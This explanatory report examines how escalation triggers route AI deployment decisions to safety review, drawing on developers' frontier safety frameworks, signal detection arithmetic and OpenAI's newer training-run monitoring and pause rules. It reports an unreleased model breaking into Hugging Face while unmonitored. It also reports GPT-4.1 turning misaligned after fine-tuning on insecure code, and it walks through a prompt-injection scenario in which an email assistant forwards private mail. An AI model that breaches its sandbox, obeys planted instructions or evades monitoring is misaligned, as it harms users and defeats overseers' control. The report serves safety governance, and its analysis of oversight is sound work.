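# Escalation triggers: what sends AI deployment decisions to safety review

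## What an escalation trigger is and how a deployment decision reaches review

An escalation trigger is a condition that, once met, sends a decision about an AI system to a review body, the person or group whose job is to judge whether it is safe. The condition might be a test score, an answer on a form or a colleague's worry. The review body might be a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or a single officer. Triggers matter because a review body, even one with excellent judgement and full authority, can act only on the decisions that reach it.

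Releasing a new model is only the most visible of a large developer's many decisions that could need review. The company may also update a model already in use, connect it to a new tool or feature, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. An engineer may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. A partner company may launch its own product that runs on the model; Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such cases. Staff may also use a model inside the company before anyone outside has it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new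 training run. A trigger tied only to new training runs would miss improvements made without one.

Most of the published rules are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what protections it will add. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that helped to invent the format, counted twelve companies with one. The frameworks usually name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things its developer does not want it to be able to do. A safeguard is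 a measure that makes harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. A system card is a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards.

### One request, six steps

Suppose a company has an assistant model that passed its safety review some months ago. A product team now wants to use the same model, without retraining, inside users' email, where it would read the inbox, draft replies and send them. The new deployment would let strangers put text in front of the model by sending an email, and the model might treat instructions in that text as if they came from its user. If it followed them, it could forward private mail or write to everyone in the address book.

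A team's idea goes through six steps to reach a decision, and the process can go wrong at any of them. First, the team registers the change. Someone then checks it against the scope clause, the part of the policy that says which models, changes and uses it covers. Next, someone tests the new system or describes it on a form. The result leads to a referral, the review body assesses the case, and a person with authority decides.

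If a deployment decision isn't registered, nobody later in the process learns that there was anything to check. For example, a team might switch a feature on for one per cent of users and call it an experiment, and if experiments need no launch ticket, the change is never logged. Coverage is the share of relevant decisions that enter the system, and it limits how many problems the later steps can find, however good their tests are.

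The scope check can be hard to apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing report on safeguards addresses. Its examples include significant new features that make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". A product manager could argue in good faith that email access is not such a feature. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and it defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Leaked email would fall far short of that. A security engineer could reply that a model that reads hostile text and acts on it, across millions of accounts, is a different system from the one the company tested.

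OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, gives the engineer some support. For models under the EU's AI Act, it lists further training and riskier integrations as possible reasons to carry out a new risk assessment and update the model's report. The increase in risk has to be material, and someone still has to judge whether it is. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but somebody has to notice the ambiguity and ask.

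Decisions about scope can also rest on a guess about abilities that nobody has measured yet. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was a gap in monitoring, but the same misjudgement could easily leave a model outside a review policy. OpenAI announced at the time that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it was still applying the framework two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the higher threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity.

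Suppose the team accepts that the email feature is in scope. If the company then runs tests, it may well run the wrong ones. The old tests on the model alone will give roughly the old scores, since the model is the same. Only a test with a mailbox attached, and hostile messages in it, measures the new risk. METR makes the related point that capability evaluations in general can significantly understate what a model can do unless testers work to draw out its abilities, and that tools can add to those abilities. If the team fills in a form instead, the answers come from the people who want to launch, and the form can miss the new risk even if they answer truthfully. For example, if it asks whether the change involves a new model, the correct answer is no.

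A bad score or a worrying answer may not lead to a referral. Someone may have set the threshold too high, the result may sit on a dashboard that no reviewer opens, or it may arrive the evening before launch. On paper, OpenAI avoids part of this problem, because the test results for every model within the framework's scope go to the advisory group whether or not a score crossed a threshold. The scope clause matters more under such a rule, because the argument between the product manager and the security engineer then settles whether reviewers see the email feature at all.

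Reviewers then need time, an accurate description of the feature and the right expertise (a specialist in biological weapons may know little about hostile email). Finally, someone decides whether to launch the feature, hold it, or launch it with conditions, such as requiring the user to approve each outgoing message. That person may disregard the reviewers' advice, or may have promised customers a launch date before the review began.

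Small losses at each step add up. For example, if registration, the scope check, the test and the referral each pass on 95% of the cases they should, about 81% of those cases reach the reviewers (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). These figures are illustrative, but the reviewers would have no direct way of knowing about the other 19%.

### Three routes to a referral

Policies differ in what turns a case into a referral. Under an evaluation-linked trigger, a case is referred when a test result crosses a threshold the company fixed in advance, so referral doesn't depend on anyone being worried or willing to speak up. In an example METR quotes, the coding company Magic must act once one of its models exceeds 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Before releasing the model or developing it much further, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned protections to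 its policy. This threshold leads to more testing rather than to a committee, but the mechanism is the same. Such a trigger responds only to what the test measures, so it would probably miss the email assistant, whose underlying abilities have not changed.

An intake form is a questionnaire that every project must complete. The project's owner answers it, and a fixed rule determines from the answers whether the project is referred to review or passes. The form can cover things that a capability test leaves out, such as whether the feature reads private data, whether it can send messages or spend money, and whether strangers can write text that the model will read. Any of these questions would flag the email assistant. This route depends on owners answering truthfully, on somebody having thought of the right questions, and on the form reaching every project, including the one-per-cent experiment.

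Discretionary escalation happens when a person decides to raise a concern that no rule requires them to raise. For example, an engineer who has seen another assistant manipulated by a hostile message might write to the safety team about the email launch. This route is valuable because it can catch dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the tests and forms. It also relies most on the individual, who has to notice the problem, decide it is worth raising, and put up with colleagues who wanted to launch on schedule.

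Companies do provide formal channels for raising concerns. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company implements it. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that gives staff a new way to ask informally about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). Both channels are mainly for suspected breaches, however, so they are not well suited to an engineer who has doubts about a launch that breaks no rule.

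Real policies combine these routes. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR also quotes, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also call for an assessment at will, presumably to cover whatever the two measures missed.

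### Referral and the power to block

None of these routes stops a launch. A referral sends a case to a review body, and many of these bodies can only advise. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework, though the board can reverse the decision. So if the group advised delaying the email assistant, the company could still launch it the next day without breaking its policy.

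A written rule can constrain a deployment decision more than an advisory committee can. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. But a company can usually rewrite its own rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's July 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which the company will not commit to following alone.

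Advisory referral still seems worth having. A leader who has read the advice must overrule it knowingly, and OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The right fix also depends on whether the case reached review. If leaders launched the email assistant against advice, the company needs to change who holds authority. If the reviewers never heard of it, the company needs better triggers, because a veto would have made no difference.

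### The missing count

Evidence on how well triggers work comes from several sources. The theory of testing shows how misses and false alarms trade off. Company frameworks and laws set out what should happen, while system cards and company announcements record some cases where a trigger fired. Press reports and former employees have described launches that skipped review. Hospitals and airlines have used triggers for decades, and researchers have studied whether staff obey them and why people withhold bad news.

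AI companies rarely publish how many deployment decisions they referred to safety review, let alone how many they should have referred but did not. A system card describes a model that reached testing, so it provides little information about changes that nobody logged. Anthropic has been more open than most. In October 2024 it listed the ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The list is useful, but it covers only faults in evaluations that took place.

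To estimate how often triggers miss changes that need review, an outsider would need a full list of the changes a company made over some period and an independent judgement on which ones needed review. Hospital researchers can do something close to this by going back through patients' charts, finding the cases that met the criteria for an emergency call, and checking whether anyone made the call. AI developers do not appear to have published anything comparable.

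## How missed cases, false alarms and test timing shape a trigger

Invented numbers can illustrate where a system of triggers loses cases, though they can't replace the missing count. A trigger is a detector, like a smoke alarm. Its hit rate is the share of decisions needing review that it sends to review, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless decisions that it sends to review.

Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on noisy evidence, separates two properties of a detector: how well the evidence distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones, and where the cut-off is set. The cut-off converts evidence that is "a matter of degree" into a yes or a no (Swets, 1992, *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*). A company can always catch more dangerous cases by lowering the cut-off, but it will also get more false alarms.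 It needs better evidence to reduce both misses and false alarms.

### An invented year of 400 changes

Suppose a developer makes 400 changes a year to its AI products, and 8 of them need safety review. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The capability test catches 70% of those 8 and flags 5% of the other 392. The corresponding rates are 60% and 15% for the intake form, and 40% and 1% for staff who raise concerns. A flag from any one route sends the change to review. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so the form is no more likely to miss a change that the test missed.

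All three routes then miss a dangerous change with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072, so the system catches about 93% of dangerous changes. None of the routes flags a harmless change with probability 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80, so the system flags about 20% of harmless changes, producing about 79 false alarms.

| What sends a change to review | Real cases caught, of 8 | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
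| Test alone | 5.6 (70%) | 20 |
| Form alone | 4.8 (60%) | 59 |
| Staff alone | 3.2 (40%) | 4 |
| Any one of the three | 7.4 (93%) | 79 |
| At least two of the three | 4.8 (60%) | 4 |
| Any one, with a fifth of changes unregistered | 5.9 (74%) | 63 |

If any one route is enough to trigger a review, the reviewers get about 86 cases a year, and roughly one in twelve needs review. Most of the false alarms come from the form. Without it, the test and the staff would catch 82% of the real cases and raise 23 false alarms a year. Adding the form catches 0.86 more real cases a year and causes 55 more needless reviews, or about 64 for each extra case. Those reviews seem worthwhile if a miss could help someone build a weapon, but not if a typical miss means a rude reply from a chatbot.

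The number of needless reviews for each extra case caught also depends on how common dangerous changes are. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who use signal detection theory to ask how much evidence scientists should demand, point out that setting a threshold properly requires knowing this base rate. If only 2 of the 400 changes needed review, the form would trigger about 260 needless reviews for each extra case it caught. A developer that has never estimated its base rate can't tell how many to expect.

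### Coverage and shared blind spots

If teams never register a fifth of all changes, the share caught falls to about 74%, although every trigger works as well as before. Even perfect triggers could catch at most 80%. Raising the test's hit rate from 70% to 90% would lift the total only to 78%, whereas registering half of the missing changes would lift it to about 84%.

Poor coverage is also hard to notice from inside the company. False alarms drop from 79 to 63, so the reviewers' queue gets shorter, and the 80 changes that nobody logged don't appear on any dashboard. The 74% figure would also be too high if unregistered changes are more dangerous than the rest. If teams tend to skip registration for the features they expect to cause trouble, half of the dangerous changes might be unregistered, and the trigger would catch only 46% of all dangerous changes. However, a colleague can notice a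 change that no system has logged. If staff caught 40% of the dangerous unregistered changes, the 74% would rise to about 82%, which is a good reason to keep discretionary escalation even in a company with excellent tests and forms.

A crude first filter can cause the same loss as poor registration, because the models it drops never reach the better tests that follow. Its cut-off therefore needs to be low. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using the amount of computing power used in training to pick out models for further scrutiny. It is easy to measure early, though they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk.

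Assuming that errors are independent also overstates how many changes the system catches. With the email assistant, the mistaken belief that an approved model is safe in any product could cause the test, the form and the staff all to miss the same change. In the extreme case, the form and the staff miss every change that the test misses, so the three routes together catch 70%, the same as the test alone.

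A milder version is probably closer to real life. Suppose 4 of the 8 dangerous changes are of a familiar kind and 4 are novel. The test catches 95% of the familiar ones and 45% of the novel ones, the form 90% and 30%, and the staff 60% and 20%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 40%, but the system now catches about 85% of the dangerous changes overall and only 69% of the novel ones. Another questionnaire built from the same list of known dangers would add little. A weaker detector that covers different changes, such as a random audit of unflagged ones, could add more.

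### How early the alarm must sound

A test can also give the right answer too late. Developers test at intervals, and a model that was below a capability threshold in March may be above it by June. An alert threshold is a lower score that gives warning in time, and a simple sum shows where it has to be:

alert threshold = capability threshold − (growth per month × months between tests + measurement error)

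Suppose scores rise by 4 points a month, the company tests every 3 months, and a score can understate the model's true ability by up to 5 points. The alert threshold must then be at least 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 points below the capability threshold. If the capability threshold is 80, the alert threshold can be no higher than 63. A model that scores 62 might really be at 67 and could reach 79 by the next test. With an alert threshold of 70, a model that scores 69 might already be at 74 and would reach 80 in about six weeks, halfway to the next test.

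The company should use the fastest plausible growth rather than the average, because growth is rarely steady and one training run can add many points at once. The interval should last until the company can act on the next result. If the analysis takes another month, the gap grows to 21 points, while monthly tests with instant results would shrink it to 9. The drawback of a wide gap is that it sets off alerts before a model is dangerous. A model gaining 4 points a month spends more than four months between 63 and 80.

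Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a "safety buffer" to cover the time between tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the buffer and lets the company test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer too small. Outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough without the figures behind it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for not explaining what the buffer was or what determined how often it tested. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to forecast informally how far scores would rise before the next round of tests, and called such forecasting an open research question.

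The range of the tests matters as well as their timing. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model danger as a single scale, on which the testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The chance of missing that an AI system has crossed the threshold is e<sup>−A</sup>, where A is the combined sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. In one illustration, with the threshold at 5 on a scale of 10, a weak but even set of tests had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. When the tests became sparse above level 6, the chance rose to 40%. A company therefore needs hard tests above the threshold as well as easier ones below it. They assume that tests never raise false alarms, so their model can't show how many needless reviews the extra tests would cause.

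*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes another kind of early warning that doesn't need a growth estimate. Companies would test for precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. A company has good reason to be confident that a model lacking even one of these skills can't do the dangerous thing, but once the model has them all, the company needs to measure the dangerous ability itself.

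### When doubt counts as a crossing

Test results are often unclear, and a policy has to specify what happens then. Under an ordinary trigger, someone must show that the model has crossed the threshold, so an unclear result leads to no action. The rule-out standard instead requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. To clear a model, the company had to map the likely routes to harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, even when researchers with an attacker's resources tried to draw them out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this kind of case an "inability argument", meaning that the system is safe because it could not cause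 serious harm even if it tried.

Another invented example shows how the rule-out standard can add false alarms. A company tests 20 models, 3 of which have crossed a threshold. The test clears 9 of the 17 harmless models, identifies 1 of the 3 dangerous ones, and leaves the other 10 in doubt (8 harmless and 2 dangerous). If the company acts only on proof of danger, it has 2 misses and no false alarms. If it follows the rule-out standard and acts on every model the test hasn't cleared, it has no misses and 8 false alarms. The test is equally good in both cases, and only the company's handling of the 10 doubtful models differs.

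Accepting four false alarms for each miss avoided seems reasonable where the harm would be catastrophic. Koessler and colleagues favour larger safety margins for more consequential and irreversible harms. They cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 × N people to 10<sup>−5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup>, so the limit is a hundred times lower for an accident that kills ten times as many people.

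The rule-out standard sends more models to review when tests become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In the alert formula, a nine-month wait between results would need a gap of 41 points. Once every new model's results are this inconclusive, the standard refers all of them and no longer helps reviewers tell them apart. The company can still apply stronger safeguards, as Anthropic has done since May 2025. But Anthropic found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

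### Teams that classify their own work

The hit rates so far are based on the assumption that the people who fill in the forms and run the tests do so in good faith, though many of them want the launch to go ahead.

Economists have measured a similar conflict of interest in banking. Germany let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, and higher estimates meant that a bank had to hold more capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it. In an earlier version of the study, they found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. More refined rules may not fix this. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), underreporting by US banks rose 50% after a change meant to capture their market risk better.

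The parallel is imperfect, since a bank that understates its risk frees up capital, while a product manager who does the same saves perhaps a few weeks. But an optimistic answer on a form is much less likely to be discovered. The economists could compare the banks' estimates with loans that later defaulted, whereas most risky AI launches probably cause no visible harm.

People can also put a project in a lower risk category without lying. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Chrysler, for example, designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, a category with easier environmental rules. Imported light trucks were taxed, so the company brought the vehicles in as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. Under the EU's AI Act, Yew and colleagues expect developers to choose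 benchmarks that make a model look unremarkable, or to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one below the law's compute threshold. The law was so new that they had little documented behaviour to draw on. The same tactics would work just as well on an internal form. The owner of the email assistant could describe it as a drafting tool and leave the sending feature for a later update.

In the worked example, suppose owners understate risks in their answers enough to halve both the form's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. The overall share of cases caught falls from 93% to 87%, and false alarms fall from 79 to about 51. The share of referrals that needed review rises from about 9% to 12%, so a manager who looked only at referrals would conclude that the form had improved.

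A test score is harder to slant, but it is open to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a form of this in which companies optimise for a compliance metric and neglect the outcome it is meant to track. If a model goes to review at a score of 63 but not at 62, a team has reason to put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, or to train it to refuse the kind of question the test asks. Either would lower the score without much changing the underlying ability.

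El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, especially on how often the gap is extreme. For a trigger, this means pressure for low scores does limited harm if scores always fall within a few points of real ability. If scores are usually accurate but occasionally far off, strong pressure tends to select the cases where they are far off. A low score is then weak evidence about danger, and pushing it lower can make matters worse.

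A measure can fail even when nobody games it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished, and only one requires people to game the measure. In another, the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values, which is roughly what happened to the quick biology tests.

Companies also face pressure to match a competitor that adopts a weaker trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't check or compare. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. For AI that automates AI research, its proposed trigger would depend on whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of progress.

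### Rules and judgement

These pressures are the best argument for fixed rules. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and that setting a limit in advance prevents this. A preset limit also makes an estimate harder to ignore. Behn and colleagues concluded from the German banks that simpler, more transparent rules would work better than adding complexity.

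Even with a rule, the company still has a reason to produce a low risk estimate if that estimate determines the outcome, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. One of their remedies is to split the work among assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the risk that someone acquires the material and another the risk that they release it, which makes it harder for any one person to manipulate the total.

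The argument for judgement is that nobody can write the right rule in advance. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and a rule written only with new models in mind would not send the email assistant to review. But judgement is weakest under a deadline. Bova and colleagues describe how people dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then try to justify doing so.

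Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them as long as risk estimates remain unreliable. Crossing a threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, which makes the threshold an escalation trigger. Wrongly blocking a launch can be very expensive, but an unnecessary review takes some staff time and perhaps causes a short delay. A company can therefore use a rigid rule for referral even if it wants discretion over the launch.

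Judgement is still useful before the review if it only adds cases, as the discretion of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer did. Discretion to remove cases is riskier. Google may reset an alert threshold after a model reaches it, but only after assessing the model and judging it still far from the dangerous level. That seems reasonable, since a badly placed alert would otherwise go off at every test. Letting someone cancel referrals before anyone has assessed them would be much worse. In the worked example, a manager who cancelled a fifth of the real referrals would cut the share of real cases caught from 93% to 74%, the same loss as leaving a fifth of all changes unregistered.

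## Company rules that tie review to test results

A company that wants a fixed rule for referral must decide what event starts a review, who determines whether that event has happened, and who can overrule the reviewers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still rely mainly on capability tests. Anthropic did too until February 2026, when it switched to regular reports, with extra analyses for models it judges to be much riskier or more capable.

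### What OpenAI's framework covers

The latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be Version 2, from April 2025, though OpenAI has promised to revise it. According to Constantin, the company now thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at Critical could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards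 during development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

To illustrate the "plausible chance" test in its scope clause, OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that the company plans to release, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only staff will use it
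- any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the model's weights, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- small updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

OpenAI's framework covers unexpectedly capable updates, but this rule is awkward to apply because someone has to know that an update is unexpectedly capable first, and the obvious way to find out is to test it. A footnote makes it easier to skip the test, because models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have risen significantly. A quick automated test of every update would solve the problem. OpenAI has such tests, but the framework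 requires them only for models already in scope.

The "plausible chance" wording has the same weakness, but it has an advantage over a fixed technical cut-off. OpenAI notes that the framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can still cover a small model trained cheaply.

The exemption for risks that an existing safeguards report already addresses narrows the scope further. It saves work, because OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards beyond those it has already tested. But a team hoping to avoid a review only has to argue that an old report still fits. That argument gets easier to make as the number of reports grows.

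### From a test score to a recommendation

Each covered model first goes through a set of automated tests. Every test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use its most powerful settings, the best supporting software available, and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous question. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

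The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so a high score alone doesn't determine the finding. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may, but need not, clear the model without further work.

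This is weaker than a rule-out standard because these steps don't require the group to treat an unclear result as a crossing. In practice, OpenAI has sometimes been stricter. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its precautions for Astra in August 2026 after concluding that it could not rule out Critical abilities.

If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions or stronger safeguards. Its recommendations are supposed to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

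OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical assessment of version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the final decision. Two reviewers could agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, and OpenAI publishes no limit like the Dutch nuclear one to settle the question. The objection applies less to referral, because the framework still sends every covered model's results to the group.

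If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the competitor has done this and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

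OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It released the model without a system card,
which is a type of safety report. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the model's better performance made a safety report more important.

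There was evidence both for and against treating GPT-4.1 as a frontier model. In OpenAI's own launch results, GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, while the older GPT-4o solved 33%. GPT-4.1 also beat o1, which version 2 names as a frontier model, on that test, but did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions. The scope clause gives examples of frontier models but no definition, so someone at OpenAI had to decide which result mattered more, and that decision determined what the public would learn.

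OpenAI gave a fuller defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. This is a reasonable argument about risk, because if the company has tested a stronger model and found it below a threshold, a weaker one is probably below it too. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1 first launched, so nobody outside the company could compare the two on launch day.

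The defence also assumes that risk rises and falls with general ability. A week after the release, TechCrunch reported tests by the AI researcher Owain Evans in which GPT-4.1, after being fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same fine-tuning. (A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer did not intend.) A referral might not have caught this either, because the framework's capability tests measure what a model can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, while Evans was testing how it behaved.

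The missing system card doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped testing GPT-4.1. OpenAI's rule about which models to test is separate from its promise to publish results for "major deployments", so a model could require testing without counting as major. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the model and cleared it, or whether someone had decided that the group didn't need to see it.

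### OpenAI's newer rules for training and internal use

Version 2 applies mostly to release. Among the dangers it tracks, only High cybersecurity ability requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. High ability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, even though a model that speeds up AI research would do most of that work inside the company.

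OpenAI began to fill this gap after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a trigger based on what a model does during training, so it can fire between capability tests. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

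This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on, as a rule-out standard does. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That gives teams a reason to argue that their own work is out of scope, so a cut-off based on a named model is probably easier to defend than one based on a "plausible chance".

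In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring teams to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The review would happen whatever the test scores were and whether or not anyone had raised a concern. In the long term, OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

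*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run. After the training team makes its case, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, which is much more power than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. The dissent report may matter as much as the vetoes, because several executives reading the same optimistic document would tend to make the same mistake.

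The guidelines also say that if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on a safety case if someone discovers a problem that undermines that case, such as a new security flaw. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had started to put these early guidelines into practice when it published them.

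OpenAI described its controls again in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. The human steps are slower, since under the August rules up to half an hour could pass before an alert went out, and another half hour while staff decided whether it was real. For internal deployment, which is a separate stage, OpenAI lists alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour.

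There is some doubt about who applies these rules at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Anthropic's move from compute to the calendar

Anthropic's older trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of other improvements. It would have left less room for a dispute like the one over GPT-4.1, because it depended on estimates of those two quantities rather than on whether the model counted as "frontier".

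Critics had doubted that testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute was frequent enough. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this shorter interval. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold rise in compute, and argued that a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold rise or less.

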